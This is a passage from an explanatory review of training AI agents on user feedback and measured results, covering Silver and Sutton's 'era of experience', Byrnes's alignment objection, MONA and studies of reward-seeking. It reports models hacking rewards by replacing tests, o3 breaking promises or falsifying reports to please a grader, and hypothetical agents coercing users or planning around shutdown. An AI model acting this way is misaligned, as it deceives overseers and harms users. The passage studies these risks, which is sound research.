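Other researchers have trained models on users' written reactions to a result, which arrive much sooner. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small model on reactions to its own work. A language model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, excluding thanks for the effort, sarcasm and silence, and then scores the attempt from 0 to 100. In two of the experiments, however, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the users' reactions.

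The largest study of real ratings comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to find conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower than average when users reported having acted on Claude's output, for example by sending a partner or relative a message it had written. This drop is partly a result of the method, because the software identified such cases largely by signs of regret.

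Training doesn't necessarily pass on users' full preference for these conversations. Sharma and colleagues took 360 test prompts designed to tempt a model into overstepping and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. When they picked answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, the share that overstepped changed little. They recommend training on users' long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction.

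But later ratings, like hindsight simulation, depend on the judge recognising a bad outcome. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, that Claude had confirmed. Some lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. Most still held these beliefs, and such conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

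## General-purpose agents: the proposal to replace human judgment with measured results

Hindsight feedback gives a judge better information, but someone still judges every answer. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, want to replace most of that judging with measurements such as a pulse or an exam mark. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that general agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this data will eventually far exceed what people have written. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with about a billion dollars in initial funding.

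### Human judgment as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton object to what they call *prejudgement*, in which an expert scores an agent's action without seeing its results. Suppose a familiar exercise plan lowers blood pressure in 40% of the people who follow it and an unfamiliar one in 60%, but experts who read the plans give the familiar one 8 out of 10 and the unfamiliar one 5. An adviser trained on these scores will recommend the unfamiliar plan less and less, while one trained on blood pressure readings three months later would recommend it more.

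When people rate an agent's work, the ceiling on its ability depends on what they can recognise as good, which is often more than they could produce. A mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found. Software can also check proofs. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The ceiling is lower where nobody can tell good work from bad by looking at it, as with much health advice.

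Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* when it comes from the agent's environment. They count a person's report as grounded if it describes a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be tasty does not. By this definition, the shoppers who rated a chatbot after learning what they had bought gave grounded feedback.

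Under this proposal, agents would also learn over longer periods. Most chatbots answer a request and retain little from it, but Silver and Sutton describe agents that track a person's sleep or progress in Spanish for months or years, and accept worse results in the short term for better ones later. The agent would use a world model to predict, for example, how a user's sleep would change if it suggested going to the gym, and would correct the model as results came in.

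### From "Reward is enough" to user-guided reward

The proposal builds on *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. The paper hypothesises that intelligence can emerge from maximising reward, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. A squirrel that only needs to avoid hunger still has to climb, recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from other squirrels.

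The hypothesis is about what an agent could learn to do, and leaves open whether people would like its goal. An agent that maximised a company's profit might become very capable and still be useless to someone who wanted to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that depends on the user. For example, a user types "improve my fitness", and a neural network chooses relevant measurements and combines them into a single reward. The user can later say how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network in response.

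In simplified form, suppose the available measurements are m₁, m₂ and so on, each with a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, and F is the user's satisfaction. Learning then happens at two levels:

agent: choose the policy that maximises 𝔼[w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …]

reward function: choose the weights whose resulting policy maximises 𝔼[F]

This has the same structure as the search for an optimal reward function in simulated evolution, except that it optimizes satisfaction instead of fitness. Silver and Sutton note the connection, and hope that a little human feedback at the upper level will support a lot of independent learning at the lower level.

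The search in the boxes experiment tried 54,000 reward functions over many simulated lives, but a user who needs a month to judge one set of weights can try only twelve a year. The reward function would therefore have to start out nearly right or be learned from many users at once, although different users may want different things.

### What a fitness score leaves out

Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a fitness agent with a function of the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, so take an invented one:

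reward = (80 − resting heart rate) + 4 × (hours of sleep) + (steps per day ÷ 1,000)

The table shows what this reward would be after three months in six cases, with invented figures.

| What happens | Heart rate | Sleep (hours) | Steps per day | Reward | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 70 | 6.5 | 5,000 | 41 | Same |
| The user takes evening walks and goes to bed earlier | 66 | 7 | 8,000 | 50 | Better |
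| The user walks much further on an injured knee | 66 | 7 | 15,000 | 57 | Worse |
| The user takes a drug that slows the heart, without needing it | 56 | 6.5 | 5,000 | 55 | Worse |
| The user clips the step counter to the dog | 70 | 6.5 | 20,000 | 56 | Same |
| A doctor removes a cancerous mole | 70 | 6.5 | 5,000 | 41 | Much better |

The evening walks raise the reward for the right reason, and at first an agent would probably learn to recommend things like them. But the dog, drug and knee cases score higher. Only the dog corrupts a measurement. In the other two cases, the heart really is slower and the user really did walk that far, but the formula leaves out pain, blood pressure, strength, mood and most diseases. For the same reason, the agent gets no reward for treating the cancer.

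User feedback can fix some of these problems. The user notices the sore knee and complains. If the reward function then subtracts 10 for reported pain, the long walks' score falls to 47, below that of the evening walks. But feedback misses problems the user doesn't notice, such as hidden bugs in code or, in this case, the unneeded drug and the mole. A yearly medical examination would catch both, but it is expensive, gives its results late, and brings back an expert's judgment.

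### Results that nobody can replay

Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent working on global warming could take its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to raise the concentration in the air by one part per million. A project that kept a million tonnes out of the air would lower the concentration by at most 0.00013 parts per million, while the seasons alone move it by about 6 parts per million each year at the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. No instrument could detect the project's effect. The agent could be rewarded for the emissions it avoided, but somebody would first have to estimate what emissions would have been without the project.

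Even a clear result may be hard to learn from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task must be replayable as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare what they do, but can't send a thousand agents to the same online shop without the shop blocking them. A year of a person's life is even harder to copy. Silver and Sutton's world model would let the agent practise on predictions, but the reward would then be only as good as the model, which is also the weakness of the simulated shops.

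They see a safety benefit in how long real-world results take. A drug designed with AI still needs long trials, which may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Science has even longer delays. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatic checks) gives the example of Copernicus. His model of the planets, published in 1543, made less accurate predictions than the old Earth-centred model. The small yearly shifts in the stars' positions that the Earth's motion should cause were first measured in 1838. A learner rewarded for accurate predictions in 1543 would have kept the old theory. Astronomers adopted the new one much sooner than 1838, partly because it explained the planets' apparent backward motion without a special assumption. Human judgment was a better guide than the available measurements in this case, though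 it had also led ancient astronomers to reject the idea that the Earth moves.

### How much people learn from language

Another objection is that reward is only one of the ways people learn. A child can learn from a parent that a mushroom is poisonous without eating it. Language can also convey more than a score. If a pupil fails a percentages exam, the tutor learns only that something went wrong, but if the teacher writes that the pupil keeps taking 20% of the sale price instead of the original price, the tutor knows which lesson to change. Training on rewards also takes far more attempts than people need. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning at work puts current models' training efficiency at about a millionth of a person's.

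Silver and Sutton reply that an agent trained on human language inherits errors along with knowledge. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

This is a good argument that language isn't enough, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without language. Copernicus had read the astronomers he disagreed with, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton accept that human data and experience are not exact opposites, and they and their critics disagree mostly about how much of each to use. The balance also matters for safety, because a model that starts by imitating human writing picks up some of the ways people treat each other.

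### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn from experience, but he thinks Silver and Sutton have no way to control what goals such systems will pursue. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the fitness agent, if capable enough, could raise its reward by forcing the user to exercise, drugging them to make them sleep, or strapping their step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's result on a Spanish exam in five years could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner.

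He applies the same reasoning to the user's feedback. An agent whose reward depends on user satisfaction can earn its reward by satisfying the user or by forcing them to say they are satisfied. He argues that adjusting the weights on a hundred measurements doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough.

A well-chosen reward may not be enough either. An agent that plans ahead usually compares plans by its value function, which can differ from the reward on plans unlike anything it has tried. Many people refuse an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which the designer of the reward would see as tampering. An AI agent could also tamper with its reward, and if it copied itself to another computer, later updates would not undo that.

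Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone over long periods increase some risks, because people have fewer chances to step in. They argue that the reward function can be corrected along the way. For example, if an agent told to make paperclips began using up the world's resources, people would become alarmed, and the reward function would change in response before much harm was done. They add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver made the same case and said he didn't claim to have the answers.

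The main disagreement is over whether correction will still work on a very capable agent. Byrnes accepts that it works now, when developers can see an agent misbehave, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to keep producing useful and profitable systems until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Such an agent might behave well for as long as anyone could switch it off.

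When a commenter asked about cheating by OpenAI's o3, Byrnes replied that developers would probably fix it with existing methods, and recent results support this view. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 test by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time over 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, and several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Silver and Sutton would also expect cheating to fall as developers corrected it, so these figures can't settle the disagreement. Settling it would take evidence about agents able to hide from their developers.

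Byrnes's most pessimistic prediction is that such an agent would be callous by default and would act kindly only when it benefited from doing so. The prediction assumes that the agent learns nearly everything from reward. He treats the friendly behaviour of today's language models as some evidence that they are friendly, because they learned it from human writing. An agent that began as a language model and then trained on years of measured results would fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows how much of what it learned from human writing it would keep.

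### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed nearly the opposite of learning from distant results. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the discounted rewards that follow it. With MONA, the credit stops at the step itself, and an overseer supplies the foresight:

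credit for step t = rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the step's immediate reward and aₜ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person or another program. The approval serves the same purpose as a value function. But a value function is trained on results, so if cheating leads to high rewards, it gives high values to the preparations for cheating. The overseer's estimate does not depend on the final score in this way.

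Byrnes describes one of the paper's cases, a coding task in which the model gets points when its program passes tests but can also replace the tests with ones that always pass. Suppose the model prepares the tests in its first step and writes the program in its second. The table uses invented numbers. Its second column shows the final reward, and its last column shows how good the program really is.

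| First step | Final reward | Overseer's approval | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ordinary tests | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Writes unusual tests that lead to a better program | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Replaces the tests with ones that always pass | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the final reward, so the model learns to replace the tests with ones that always pass, and its programs score 0.3 for real quality. MONA bases the first step's reward only on the overseer's approval, so the model keeps ordinary tests and its programs score 0.6. The overseer only has to judge that always-passing tests don't look like a helpful step, without knowing that they are a way to cheat.

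The second row shows MONA's drawback. The best plan starts with a step that the overseer underrates, so the model never learns it, and real quality stays at 0.6 instead of reaching 0.8. Silver and Sutton want to remove this limit. They see a strategy nobody understands as a discovery, whereas MONA is designed on the view that it is a danger. Byrnes thinks both views are right, and that MONA is too limiting because truly general agents will probably need long-term goals.

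The MONA paper treats the split between foresight from training and foresight from approval as adjustable. Designers could, for instance, assign credit across an hour of work but not across a month. The model can still learn to fool the overseer within a single step, for example with a flattering explanation, but Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of hacking easier to deal with than a plan spread over many steps.

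### Testing whether a model follows its grader

The danger discussed so far is a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A model could also score well in training for the wrong reason, as the comparison with human evolution suggested. For example, a coding assistant might have learned to do whatever earns a reward from the *grader*, the program that scores its work. It would behave just like an assistant that tries to help users, until the grader rewarded something the users didn't want.

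Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to create that disagreement deliberately in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower, since a model can learn one trick for passing tests without reasoning about graders at all.

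They changed what a model took to be true by training it on invented documents such as company memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader preferred one way of writing Python and another party, such as users, preferred an alternative. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a model writes code in style f, the measure is

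gap = R(grader wants f, users want the alternative) − R(grader wants the alternative, users want f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither answer was better. They had first tried documents about one party at a time, but models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They did not state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might guess it was being tested.

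The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party. It failed for the model trained to please users, which it measured as leaning slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attributed this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

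They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law.

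### Breaking a promise to please the grader

A more worrying test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. In each task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then turned out to need that tool to finish. According to some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. According to others, the reverse was true. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, over about 300 attempts per case.

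| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it read any documents. The documents about honesty changed its behaviour the most, and it usually kept its word once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model could therefore do very well on an evaluation it recognised as a test of honesty, but if it kept its promises only for the grader, it might stop when nobody was grading. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

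Training that taught models to cheat had a similar effect. On one Python style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to hack its reward. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 15.

There are several reasons for caution. The rise during o3's training was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise-breaking tasks, but smaller and mixed on the others. The honesty comparison covers only two versions of one model. Later versions might simply absorb documents better, though Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor the other explanations they examined accounted for the results. Some models also recognised the set-up. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote what the user wanted, which could mean that it was loyal to users or that it expected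 to be graded on loyalty.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on automatic checks, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it suggests that training on automatic checks doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

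Where reward-seeking appears, it may stay within limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including badly made ones that rewarded cheating. The model cheated often on graded work but refused to help with a terrorist plot as firmly as ordinary Claude did. However, the researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests too when they told it that it would be graded and left the grader in plain view. The study therefore offers little reassurance about the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, which would be measured throughout their working lives.

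### Why training could favour reward-seeking

A biologist's formula helps explain how reward-seeking could spread without anyone rewarding it. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 attempts at a task include some reasoning about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.7, while the other 80 earn 0.5. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 20% to (20 × 0.7) ÷ (20 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.5), or about 26%. The Price equation, which biologists use for inherited traits, gives the same answer:

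change in share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward = 0.032 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.06

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. If capable attempts happen to mention the grader more often, rewarding those attempts will also increase the mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirmed this in a small artificial learner trained with GRPO. A trait linked to good actions became more common although the reward ignored it, and a trait linked to bad actions became rarer. A trait that none of the learner's actions displayed could not become more or less common.

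*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework of this kind, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested it on several real training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

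More varied training favours reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates. With 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 updates, and with 1,000 kinds it gets about one. Working out what the grader checks is useful on every task, so it can gain from all 1,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simplified mathematical model, found that enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a related behavioural selection model, in which the outcome depends on how much a pattern of thinking helps itself get selected and how likely it was to begin with.

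The theory describes which traits spread, but someone still has to define a trait and detect it before applying the formula. The theory also applies to good strategies, such as working out what the user needs. That helps on every task, just as working out what the grader rewards does, so a variety of tasks doesn't by itself favour aiming at the grader. Aiming at the grader gains its advantage on tasks where the grader is wrong.

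Suppose half of a model's attempts follow the grader and half serve the user. On 950 of 1,000 kinds of task, both approaches receive the same average reward of 0.8. On the other 50, the grader is faulty and gives a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for serving the user. Across all tasks, following the grader then averages 0.81 and serving the user averages 0.76. If each approach grows in proportion to its average reward, following the grader rises from 50% of attempts to about 93% after 40 rounds, although 95% of the graders were sound. If 40 of the 50 faulty graders were repaired before training, that share would reach only about 62%.
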